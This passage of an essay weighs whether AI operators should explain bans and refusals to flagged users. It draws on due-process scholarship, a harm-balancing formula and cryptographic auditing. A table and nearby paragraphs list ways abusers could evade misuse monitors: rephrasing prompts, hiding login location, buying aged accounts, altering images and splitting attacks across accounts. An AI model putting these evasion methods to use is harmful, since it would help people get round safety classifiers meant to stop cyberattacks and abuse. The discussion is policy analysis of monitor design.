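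Lazar illustrates this with a town that appoints 100 litter constables at random, tells only the constables and keeps no record. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot tell whether he has any authority, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constable any.

In a 2023 revision of the paper, Lazar applies this to OpenAI's GPT-4. A refusal could come from a content filter, the underlying model or its later training, and it corresponded "only obscurely" to OpenAI's terms. Lazar argues that citizens need to know which rules the model applied, on what evidence, who was responsible and whether a trivial change to the input would have reversed the result. He does not ask for a technical account of the model.

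An operator could meet much of this requirement by explaining how its system works in general, without explaining every ban. Lazar thinks general explanations are more urgent than individual ones when each decision matters little but all of them together matter a lot. An operator could therefore satisfy him without the developer knowing which message led to her ban.

Lazar argues that a company can rely on its users' consent to its terms only if they have a reasonable alternative, and that giving up digital services altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one. This argument is less convincing for a single chatbot, since someone who rejects OpenAI's terms can accept Google's. He also argues that one person's consent can burden people who never agreed. At Belo, for example, a company-wide ban cut off more than 60 people, regardless of who had accepted the terms.

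*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to sign away basic rights, even if a utilitarian calculation suggests they would be better off. That is a good reason not to enforce a term that lets a company accuse someone of child exploitation and refuse to hear an answer. The argument is much weaker when a chatbot withholds one reply.

Lazar's argument faces a difficulty because he believes that governing power also needs democratic authorisation, and no electorate has authorised OpenAI to decide what people may ask a chatbot. On his view, then, even perfect explanations would not make its bans fully legitimate. They could still make the bans more legitimate, since Lazar accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees. Someone might also object that a chatbot company doesn't govern its users, any more than a shop governs a customer it turns away.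 This objection is plausible for a small service, but less so for a company that decides which of its users to report to the police.

### Due process for software

*Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) is about government agencies. The US Constitution binds these agencies but mostly does not apply to private companies. Some of Citron's criticisms still apply to both. She observed that hearing officers tend to presume that computers are infallible, and a company's appeals staff may well do the same.

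Citron also found a flaw in the test that American courts use to decide how much procedure a case deserves. Working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit builds up over many corrected decisions. Suppose it costs $200,000 to find out why a detector makes mistakes, and each wrongful ban costs its victim $50. The investigation would not be worth it for one appeal, but it would be for all 4,995 wrongly flagged people, who lose $249,750 between them. An operator that considers each appeal separately will never find the investigation worthwhile.

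She proposes relying less on individuals to prove that a system is wrong and more on officials who test it themselves. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, object to relying on such oversight alone. They write that recent American proposals focus on advance and systemic regulation, and they want to add an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process. If an audit finds that 98% of bans are correct, the developer still does not know whether hers is among the other 2%.

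The freedom to leave does little for a user who wants to contest an accusation. A nurse accused of sexually exploiting children wants the accusation withdrawn, and only the company that made it can do that. But a right to contest may require less disclosure than Vredenburgh's right, because it covers only what the user needs to reply. If Google restores an account within seconds of a text-message check, the owner has little left to contest.

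Other philosophers reject a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, including explanations of specific bureaucratic decisions. On this view, a wrongly banned user could complain about the mistake but usually not about the company's silence. The company might still have good reason to explain itself if explanations correct many errors and do little harm.

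Some people would also prefer an accurate monitor to one that explains itself, just as a patient would choose the more effective of two drugs even if nobody knew how it worked. Lazar replies that trials have measured how well the drug works and that patients and doctors generally want the same thing. Users of AI services usually have neither assurance, because operators publish few error rates and have different interests from the people they flag. A missed attack can bring an operator lawsuits and bad headlines, while a wrongful ban may lose it one subscription.

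### When reasons help abusers

The main argument for secrecy is that abusers will use an explanation to avoid detection. In *The algorithm game* (2018), Bambauer and Zarsky describe a series of moves and countermoves. An algorithm cannot directly observe some characteristics, such as whether someone intends a crime, so it relies on proxies like the wording of a request. People change their behaviour to get a better result, and the operator adjusts the algorithm in response. Bambauer and Zarsky count a change as gaming only if it alters the algorithm's estimate of a characteristic without altering the characteristic itself. A criminal who replaces "a list of common passwords" with a vaguer phrase is gaming the classifier, because he still intends to break in.

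Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that governments and companies often invoke this danger without showing that it is real. In their extreme example, police in Baltimore County would not disclose even the legal requirements for using a device that tracks mobile phones. Knowing that officers need a court order would hardly help a suspect avoid being tracked.

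Cofone and Strandburg ask how closely a proxy tracks what the operator cares about, how easily people can change it, and whether changing it leads to a wrong decision. The table applies the first two questions to signals that monitors use.

| Signal | How closely it tracks misuse | How an abuser could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a request | Loosely, since defenders write similar things | Rephrase it in seconds |
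| Country of login | Loosely | Hide the location with common software |
| Age and payment history of the account | Loosely | Wait, or buy or steal an old account |
| Match with a known illegal image | Closely | Alter the file, if he knows which one matched |
| Weeks of attacks on the same server | Closely | Stop, or divide the work between accounts |

Cofone and Strandburg conclude that people can game algorithms only in a narrow range of situations, partly because they usually have little control over the data. For example, a borrower cannot easily invent ten years of repayments. But chatbot users write their own prompts and can rewrite them immediately, so this conclusion is less reassuring for a prompt classifier than for a credit score.

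How much an explanation helps an abuser also depends on what he already knows. When a chatbot refuses a request, he learns that this wording failed and can try another, so an explanation mainly saves him some attempts. If the operator silently watches his account and bans him weeks later, he learns much more from an explanation. Telling a user that she logged in from an unsupported country reveals nothing if the list of supported countries is public.

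The last of their questions is whether the changed behaviour leads to a wrong decision. If the developer learns that her request lacked proof of permission and supplies it, the classifier's estimate improves because it has better information. But if the operator accepts a sentence like "I own this site", a criminal will write that too. Asking her to place a code on the site would be safer, because only someone who controls the server can do that. The operator could then tell every flagged user exactly what was missing without helping many attackers.

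As Cofone and Strandburg point out, operators can hide a weak proxy or invest in a stronger one, and their own interests affect which they choose. Secrecy costs less and can hide a poor detector from customers. Abusers gain almost nothing from knowing how many innocent people a monitor flags, so an operator that withholds its error rates as well as its detection methods is probably worried about more than abusers.

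### Comparing cleared users with escaped abusers

In the worked example, the monitor flagged 900 abusers and 4,995 innocent people. Suppose that giving reasons lets 20% of the innocent people clear themselves when they otherwise would not have, and teaches 10% of the abusers enough to escape detection next time. Giving reasons then helps 999 innocent people and lets 90 abusers escape, or about 11 innocent people for every abuser. Giving reasons is worthwhile unless one escaped abuser does more than about 11 times as much harm as one wrongful penalty.

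In general, let *W* and *A* be the numbers of wrongly and rightly flagged people, *r* the share of the first group whom reasons help, and *e* the share of the second group who escape because of them. Disclosure is worthwhile if

harm of one escape ÷ harm of one wrongful penalty < (*r* × *W*) ÷ (*e* × *A*)

The case for giving reasons is weaker when the monitor is more accurate. After the second check in the first section's table, about 500 innocent people and 855 abusers remained flagged. If giving reasons again cleared 20% of the innocent people and let 10% of the abusers escape, it would clear 100 innocent people and let about 86 abusers escape, so the break-even ratio would fall from 11 to about 1.2. An operator that wants to keep its methods secret therefore has to show that its flags are usually right, which it cannot do if only 15% of them are correct.

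The 20% and 10% are invented, but an operator could measure them for a fairly harmless misuse such as spam. It could send detailed notices to a random half of the accounts it suspends and short ones to the rest. Comparing the halves would show how many more innocent people win their appeals, and how many more spammers return undetected, when the notices are detailed. Some users suspect that nobody reads the appeals. If so, giving reasons would achieve little, and the experiment would show that too.

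The calculation also treats an escape as permanent. If the operator retrains its classifier a month later, the 90 abusers may have only a month's advantage. But frequent changes hurt honest users, because an explanation that was accurate in October may be useless in November. Matt Brown, the penetration tester, complained that rules changed without warning.

Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for whom an arrangement has to be justifiable to each person it affects, so she would not settle the question by adding up harms. On this approach, 999 people who each lost a chatbot account do not automatically outweigh one person seriously hurt by an abuser who escaped. It can also favour disclosure, because the nurse could reasonably reject a policy that left her unable to answer a terrible accusation just to make abusers slightly easier to catch.

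### Cyberattacks, child abuse and biological weapons

The case for giving reasons is probably strongest for cyber misuse, because false alarms are common and many attackers whom a monitor stops could run an openly available model instead. If half of the harm after an escape would have happened anyway, the escape can be twice as harmful before withholding reasons becomes the better policy, so the break-even ratio rises from 11 to 22. An operator could still reasonably tell a suspected ransomware gang less than it tells someone repairing a television.

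For child abuse, the result depends on how much harm the accusation does. If leaving an abuser's account open does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful ban, as assumed in an earlier section, the ratio is far above 11 and the operator should stay silent. But if the accusation makes a wrongful ban ten times as harmful, the ratio drops to 9.9, and disclosure is narrowly better. Nobody can measure these harms precisely enough to rely on such a small difference. The operator would do better to look for an explanation that helps abusers less, such as the date and type of activity but not the picture.

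The case for secrecy is strongest for biological weapons. Suppose that one escape in 100,000 leads to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Each escape then causes 0.1 deaths on average, which is far worse than 11 innocent people losing chatbot accounts. Real attackers would presumably be much rarer than in the worked example, which favours disclosure. If the flagged users included nine attackers instead of 900, giving reasons would clear about 1,110 innocent people per escape. But many people would rather see 1,110 strangers lose a chatbot than accept a one-in-100,000 chance of such an attack.

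The case for secrecy also depends on who the opponent is. In a 2006 article that Cofone and Strandburg quote, the legal scholar William Stuntz argued that most criminals are "not too bright", but the most dangerous terrorists will use whatever information they can get. Someone capable of building a biological weapon could learn a lot from a short explanation that a spammer would ignore.

Still, this justifies withholding only what would help an attacker. A company can tell a virologist that a classifier for biological weapons blocked her request without telling her which step of her protocol triggered it. If she only loses one reply, that explanation may be enough. If the company closes her account, it could have a specialist call her and her laboratory, which would give it new evidence without putting the detector's weak points in writing.

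### Giving each person what they can use

Operators can disclose different information to different people. The user could see the rule and the flagged content, an internal reviewer could see the score, and an outside auditor could see the detection logic. The table divides disclosure to users into steps, again with invented numbers based on the 4,995 innocent people and 900 abusers.

| What the user learns | Innocent people cleared | Abusers who escape | Extra people cleared per extra escape |
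|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 250 (5%) | 9 (1%) | 28 |
| Also the flagged content | 999 (20%) | 90 (10%) | 9 |
| Also how the detector scored it | 1,099 (22%) | 450 (50%) | 0.3 |

On these assumptions, the last step clears only 100 more innocent people and lets 360 more abusers escape. It would be worthwhile only if an escape did less than a third as much harm as a wrongful penalty. Most users can defend themselves once they know what they are accused of, and knowing how the detector works mainly helps someone who wants to defeat it. But a user whose harmless request keeps triggering the classifier may need to know which phrase is responsible, and a support agent could tell her after checking her account.

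To a reviewer, a score of 0.93 looks like a 93% chance of guilt, which it usually isn't, and staff who presume the computer is right may read the conversation with that number in mind. The operator could have reviewers read the conversation and record a view before they see the score. It could then show them how often past flags with similar scores were correct, which is more informative than the score.

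Lazar proposes something similar for the public. He accepts that explaining a system to the people it affects can make it easy to game, but argues that a company can explain it to democratic representatives in a secure setting, as an army should when it uses AI against an enemy. Citron and Pasquale (2014) argue in *The Scored Society* that regulators should be able to test scoring systems and that individuals should have a meaningful chance to challenge their scores. Under EU law, a court or data-protection authority can already examine trade secrets that a company withholds from the user.

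### Checking a secret detector

Outsiders could check a good deal about a detector even if the operator doesn't publish it. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) discusses the limits of both transparency and auditing and proposes technical tools to supplement them. A 2016 summary of the work recommends designing systems around "invariants", facts that are true for every input, so that overseers can verify the particular things they need to know.

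They concentrate on the invariant of procedural regularity, which means that the operator announces a rule in advance and applies it consistently. Two cryptographic tools can prove this while keeping the rule secret. With a commitment, the operator publishes a digital seal computed from the detector and its threshold. The seal reveals neither, but it no longer matches if the operator changes either one. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that a particular result came from the sealed detector, without revealing how the detector works.

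Suppose an operator publishes a seal on 1 December and flags the developer the next day with a score of 0.93. The operator could later prove that the sealed detector gave her request that score, and that it applied the same 0.90 threshold to her as to everyone else. If the operator lowers the threshold for users with past violations, as Anthropic says it may, the sealed rule would have to include that adjustment. Such proofs take much more computing than running the model, so an operator might produce them only for disputed cases.

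A proof of this kind would protect her against an operator that secretly made an exception for her or changed its rule afterwards. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* describes records that nobody can back-date, which could also stop a company from inventing a reason after an appeal. But a rule can be applied consistently and still be bad. A detector that flagged every request containing the word "password" would pass the test. Kroll and colleagues treat procedural regularity as a basis for further investigation, for example into discrimination.

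Cryptography might also help with reports to the police, where the company and the police each have part of the information. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* describes a system for secret surveillance orders in which judges, police and companies jointly compute statistics and prove that they followed the rules. A trial implementation ran efficiently at the scale of the US federal courts. OpenAI and the police could perhaps use the same method to publish how many reports were false alarms without revealing who was reported.

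People still have to judge whether the flags were right. An auditor with access to the conversations could recheck a random sample of bans and see whether the reasons in the notices were true. The auditor could then publish each rule's error rate and keep the thresholds confidential. The detection logic could also leak through the auditor's access, so Lazar's secure setting makes sense here too.

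The auditor's independence would matter a great deal, because a firm the operator selects and pays has a reason to be lenient and may see only the cases the operator hands over. The sample should include users who never appealed, for the same reasons that apply to Anthropic's figures.

Audits work better alongside individual appeals than in place of them. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, which is about government AI, notes that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Complaints about blocked television repairs led an OpenAI engineer to acknowledge a problem with the classifier's decision boundary. An auditor randomly sampling all of OpenAI's traffic could easily have missed the problem, because so few people were doing that kind of work.

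OpenAI must undergo audits under the Digital Services Act from January 2027, but an auditor could find that the company had properly assessed the risks to fundamental rights without reading any banned user's conversations.
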